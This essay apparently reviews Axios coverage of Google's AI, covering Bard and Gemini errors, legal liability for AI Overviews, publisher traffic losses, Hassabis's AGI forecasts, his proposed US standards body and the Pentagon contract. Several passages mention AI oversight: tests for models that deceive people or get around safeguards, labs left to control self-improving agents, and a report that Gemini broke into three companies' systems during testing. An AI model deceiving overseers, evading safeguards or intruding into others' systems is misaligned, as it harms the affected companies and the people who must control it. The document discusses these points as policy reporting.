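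Two earlier failures had also spread widely. In one, during a February 2023 demonstration, Bard falsely said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Google had chosen the example for its own publicity, so the mistake was good evidence that nobody had checked it properly, though a single error is almost no evidence of how often Bard was wrong.

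In February 2024, Gemini often refused to generate images of white people, and it depicted Nazis and Founding Fathers as racially diverse. After an outcry, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. The errors recurred across similar requests, which suggested a fault in the design rather than a few unlucky results. Platformer counted AI Overviews as Google's third botched AI launch and argued that the launches were getting worse. Three memorable failures are too few to establish a trend, although advice to eat rocks is more dangerous than a mistake about a telescope.

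### Legal liability for wrong answers

In the US, Section 230 protects websites from most lawsuits over material that other people provide. Axios also suggested that Google might lose this protection for AI Overviews because it was now writing the answers itself.

A German court has since accepted similar reasoning. Connor (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that two publishing companies had sued in Munich after AI Overviews falsely connected them with subscription traps and fraud. Google argued that it had not adopted the third-party content as its own and that users could check the links. The court rejected both arguments and ordered Google to stop spreading the claims.

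German law normally holds a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* explains that the Munich judges treated the overview differently because it composed new statements, including some that appeared on none of the cited pages. The judges also said that the web would be unusable without search engines but not without AI summaries. Google said it would appeal. A German ruling can't settle how American courts will read Section 230, but it shows that the concern in Axios's story was realistic.

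### Search traffic and publishers

Axios called the effect on publishers "probably far larger" than the problem of accuracy. It cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that search engine volume would fall 25% by 2026, and said many publishers expected an even sharper drop in their search traffic. That traffic depends on how many searches end in a click on publishers' sites, as well as on how many searches people make.

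The evidence for Gartner's prediction is weak. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes a study of 2,041 Americans who started using chatbots in the first year the tools were available. Their searches hardly changed for about five months and then fell by 21.7%. That is close to Gartner's figure, but it applies only to people who had started using chatbots every week. Google's search advertising revenue was still growing in late 2025, so a 25% fall in its searches looks unlikely, though rising ad prices could hide some decline.

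Publishers were right to worry about clicks. In the first four months of 2026, as many as 68% of US Google searches ended without a visit to another website. Pew Research Center had found in March 2025 that people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of those without one. Google doesn't show summaries at random, so some of that difference may come from the kinds of questions that get them. A randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen, which Xu and colleagues cite, is better evidence. In it, overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and did not make users more satisfied.

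Pichai's defence in the 2024 story was that links inside an overview get more clicks than links outside it. This can be true even if publishers lose traffic overall, because he compared two positions on a page, while the experiment compared pages with and without an overview.

Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) cited data from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that page views from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025. Over two years, small publishers lost 60% of their traffic from search engines, while large publishers lost 22%. Visits from ChatGPT more than tripled in 2025, but chatbots still supplied less than 1% of referrals. Publishers' total page views fell by only 6%, which Axios called normal for a year without major elections.

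That July, Axios' *The digital world disruption* (2026) used the same 34% figure to support a claim of "total collapse" in Google Search traffic, and left out the 6%. That is a severe loss, but about two-thirds of the traffic remained. Axios has a stake in this, since it loses visitors to Google's answers and was working with other companies to get their material into chatbots' answers.

In May 2025 Axios predicted that AI Mode would make publishers' losses worse. Traffic fell sharply in the following months, but Chartbeat's figures don't separate the effects of AI Mode from those of AI Overviews or of people moving to other chatbots. The marketing firm Seer Interactive found that click rates fell 41% in a year even on searches without an AI Overview, for reasons that remain unclear.

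On 3 June 2026, Britain's competition regulator ordered Google to credit publishers with clear links in its AI answers and to let them keep their material out of its AI search features. Google has up to nine months to comply, so publishers may not see any effect on their traffic until spring 2027.

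## Interviews with Google's leaders on AI safety and responsibility

Most of what Axios published from Google's leaders about safety in 2025 and 2026 came from Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026. Fried is confirmed as the interviewer for only one of these stories, her September 2026 conversation with Google's general counsel, Halimah DeLaine Prado. The technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz interviewed Hassabis on stage at Google I/O in May 2025, and Axios co-founder Mike Allen did so that December. Hassabis also spoke to Axios in February 2025, May 2026 and July 2026, but it isn't clear which of its reporters interviewed him.

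Fried interviewed Sundar Pichai for "Axios on HBO" before Gemini existed. Pichai has since talked to Nilay Patel of The Verge about search and AGI, and James Manyika, another senior Google executive, has discussed automation with Casey Newton in Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*.

### Racing and international rules

Hassabis gave the first of these interviews at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, he argued that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. He said rules could help, but only if most countries accepted them, because otherwise "you'll get nations competing". He doubted they would, citing climate policy as a discouraging example. The US and UK had just refused to sign the summit's communique on AI safety, which critics had already faulted for lacking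 enforceable commitments.

He said governments, companies, academics and civil society would all have to take part in a remedy, but he had no specific plan for bringing them together. He also wanted economists, philosophers and social scientists to spend more time on what the world should be like after AGI arrives.

His remarks on open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, were also unresolved. He called Google a "huge proponent" of open source because sharing research speeds up progress. He then asked how anyone could stop "bad actors" from using general-purpose technology for harmful ends, and predicted that companies would build powerful agents regardless because the agents would be so useful. The story does not indicate how Google decides which of its own models to release openly.

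### When Hassabis expects AGI

At I/O in May 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin walked on stage unannounced during Kantrowitz's interview with Hassabis. Asked whether AGI would come before or after 2030, Brin said just before and Hassabis said just after. Hassabis joked that he had to deliver the advance, while Brin only had to call for it, Axios reported in the next morning's AI+.

That December, Hassabis told Allen that AGI was "5 to 10 years away", or between late 2030 and late 2035. In Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), he guessed that it would take one or two more breakthroughs as important as the transformer (the design behind today's language models) or AlphaGo (DeepMind's Go-playing program). In May 2026 he still expected AGI around 2030 but thought 2029 was possible. He said he had grown more confident that the industry was on the right technical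 path, partly because agents had progressed.

Axios wrote in AI+ of a "shrinking timeline". That is fair compared with December, when the middle of his range was about 2033. But his estimate had hardly changed since May 2025, and the time left had shrunk mostly because a year had passed. The questions also differed, since Kantrowitz asked about only one date.

The definition of AGI also varied. In the Paris story, Axios described AGI as systems that do a broad range of tasks faster and better than people. In a July 2026 essay, Hassabis defined it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. His definition is much stricter, so a system could meet the first years before the second. None of the stories includes a test he would accept as proof of AGI, so it will be hard to tell whether his forecast was right.

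Hassabis closed Google's I/O presentation in May 2026 by saying that humanity was in "the foothills of the singularity". The singularity usually means the point when AI improves so fast that people can no longer predict what follows. A few hours later, he told Semafor that he had wanted to be "authentic", and that by the singularity he meant "the era that we're in". He told Axios that he had deliberately used "a little bit provocative" terms to make governments, economists and the public prepare. Both explanations may be true, but Axios did well to get him to admit the second, which is more useful to readers because it shows that he meant the phrase partly as persuasion.

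### From a "practice run" to a US watchdog

Allen also interviewed Hassabis on stage at I/O in 2026, according to digifella's *Demis Hassabis on AGI’s Imminent Arrival and AI’s Scientific Transformation* (2026), a set of notes on the video. Hassabis discussed safety at greater length in a separate interview afterwards, which Axios' *DeepMind CEO* covers. He said the coming year of AI agents would be "a little bit like a practice run" for AGI. Anthropic's Mythos model had caught businesses and governments unprepared, which he called a "good warning shot". He had told Allen in December that cyberattacks on energy and water systems were "probably almost already happening".

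He therefore wanted safety work to be "accelerated", and welcomed a possible executive order that would make companies test new models before release. He said he was discussing safety measures with the heads of other leading labs, but declined to say what the measures were. He said all the leading labs were "quite focused on" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems substantially speed up their own development, and that it carried risks. He thought only a "soft" version existed so far, in coding agents that make engineers more productive.

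In June, Hassabis told a Stanford audience that he feared a "race to the bottom" among the labs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). On 14 July, seven weeks after the "practice run" interview appeared, he published the details he had withheld. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* begins with his claim that AGI is probably "only a few short years away" and could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. He writes that advanced models already threaten cybersecurity, that nuclear and biological dangers may soon follow, and that people will later need ways to keep control of agents that improve themselves. He is confident that researchers can solve the technical problems if they have enough time, but thinks commercial and geopolitical competition is denying them that time.

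He proposes a standards body that the US government would establish and oversee. He models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices Wall Street under a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI companies would probably provide most of its funding. At first, they would voluntarily submit their most advanced models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before a company could deploy it in the US. The body would eventually write its own secret tests so that companies could not tune their models to do well on them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

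In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis gave some details that are not in the essay. He said that he had heard "very positive" noises from the Trump administration, that he wanted the body running "before year-end", and that other lab leaders agreed with him at a high level. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, supports the last point, reporting that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published plans that also included independent testing and a US-led body, though the three disagreed about Washington's role.

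In Paris, he insisted that rules had to be international, but he now wants to begin with one country and hopes that others will adopt its standards. That is more practical, but he wants the rules to cover foreign and open models, and a foreign lab that doesn't need American customers could ignore them. He told Axios that within 18 months, open models could have dangerous abilities "beyond any government's control".

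The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged the proposal a good start but insufficient, and collected other people's criticisms in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* (2026). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, objected that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once tests showed that a model was dangerous. That is a little unfair, since a model that failed a mandatory test could not be sold in the US. Peter Wildeford objected that FINRA is a poor template because the industry might capture its regulator, and Mowshowitz agreed that the new body would need an equivalent of the SEC above it.

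Eli Tyre asked a harder question, whether a company could escape review by never releasing a model and using it only to develop stronger AI. This matters because the self-improvement work Hassabis has discussed happens inside the labs. Hassabis's essay ties the 30-day review to a model's release and doesn't address models that stay inside a company.

Axios quoted no critics of the plan on its website or in AI+. It did report why the plan appealed to companies. In June the US government had frozen Anthropic's strongest models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Axios wrote in AI+ that Hassabis was "effectively endorsing" what the administration had already begun while asking for clearer standards. A predictable review of up to 30 days would suit Google better than a sudden ban, so the proposal served its commercial interests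 as well as safety.

### The general counsel on human judgment

DeLaine Prado spoke to Fried more narrowly about AI in legal work. She called AI "a complement, not a replacement" for lawyers and said it could not make the final decision. Her department already uses it to mark up contracts, track regulations, prepare for litigation and find institutional knowledge. She also hoped it would help small firms and legal aid organisations compete with richer practices.

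She was not very worried about junior lawyers losing the work they learn from. She said the profession would adapt, as it had when lawyers moved from law libraries to databases such as Westlaw. The comparison is imperfect, because lawyers who find cases in a database still have to write the argument themselves, while a language model can write it for them.

Under her principle, a lawyer who makes the final decision is also to blame for a false citation. The federal appeals court in Fried's story took a similar view, stressing that it was punishing two lawyers for failing in their duties of competence and candour, not simply for using AI. But this division of responsibility is convenient for a company that sells the tool. Google had made a related argument in Munich, where it told the court that people could check the links in AI Overviews.

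Fried also lists risks to confidentiality and legal privilege, and the risk that automated systems will spread existing bias, but she includes no response from DeLaine Prado to any of them. Google has more control over these risks than over a lawyer's carelessness because it builds the system and can decide how to store a client's documents.

### The Pentagon contract

Google's military work is the hardest test of its leaders' statements. In 2018, Hassabis, Jeff Dean and DeepMind pledged not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google's AI Principles of the same year ruled out weapons and surveillance. The company dropped those exclusions in February 2025, the month of the Paris interview, in a post Hassabis co-wrote. Axios's Paris story doesn't mention the change.

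On 1 May 2026 the US Department of War named Google as one of eight companies with agreements on using AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent Google's deal and later resigned over it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner says he wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways of overseeing military use, and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Turner says they did nothing with it before Google signed, and that the contract contains no restrictions against "killer robots or mass AI spying". Over 250 DeepMind employees had signed his petition asking Dean to oppose the deal.

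Turner quotes Hassabis as answering that "nothing's changed about our principles". Google also says that it oversees its public-sector work. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. That penalty helps explain why Google signed.

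Turner warns that readers can't verify his descriptions of private conversations and should weigh them accordingly. His account of how Hassabis and the policy staff handled the proposal is one side of a dispute. The change to the AI Principles, however, is public. The old text prohibited weapons work and the new one does not, so Hassabis's statement is hard to accept if he means Google's written rules. He may mean that the company's broader values are the same.

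After Turner left, the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October 2026 over Google's current military contracts, Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

### The responsibility team and Gemini 4 Argon

In August 2026 news emerged that Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* described concerns that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. The move is defensible because a team outside DeepMind no longer answers to the people whose models it reviews. The reviewers could be freer to object, but they might learn about problems later. The effect will depend on whether they still see models early and can delay a release, which isn't clear from the transfer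 alone.

The release of Gemini 4 is better evidence in Google's favour. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google said on 30 September it would keep its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. Two weeks later, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out Google's approach to the model's safety and security. Google had waited months for a flagship model and had rivals to catch, so restricting the launch probably lost it customers, whereas an executive can call for caution in an interview without losing any.

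Safety may not have been Google's only reason for restricting Argon. After the government froze Anthropic's models, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners that officials had vetted. Google may have wanted to avoid similar trouble, and outsiders could not tell from the decision alone whether that was a motive.

In September Google told Sabin that it had contacted the three companies whose systems Gemini broke into during testing, and that its testing partner had since changed its procedures.

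### Questions missing from the published interviews

Some obvious questions go unanswered in the published stories, though readers can't tell whether a reporter didn't ask them or an editor cut the replies.

In Paris, Hassabis said racing was making AI less safe, though he runs one of the main competitors. The natural follow-up was to ask what Google would give up to slow the race, and whether it would do so if OpenAI did not. The July story needed a similar question, such as whether Google would give its next model to outside testers 30 days early. Google didn't have to wait for a new standards body to do that, and a promise would have been easy to check. Axios could also have asked what test result would justify a slowdown.

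The Pentagon contract was already public when Hassabis discussed safety with Axios in May 2026. Turner had criticised it on X, which Fortune reported on 4 May, about two weeks before I/O. The interview covers government testing, self-improving AI and the indifference of economists, but not the contract. Axios reported employees' anger about the contract in July, in its story on morale at DeepMind. Turner published his essay on 15 July, a day too late for the watchdog story to cover it.

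As Google's top lawyer, DeLaine Prado was well placed to discuss the contract's limits, and she could also have said what the company owes a law firm if Google's software approves a false citation. Fried's story does not cover either subject or the transfer of the responsibility team the month before.

Patel got a concession from Pichai by asking a more specific question in their interview. According to PPC Land, he showed Pichai an AI answer from Google's search engine, and Pichai acknowledged a gap between what the AI had expressed and what the query probably called for.
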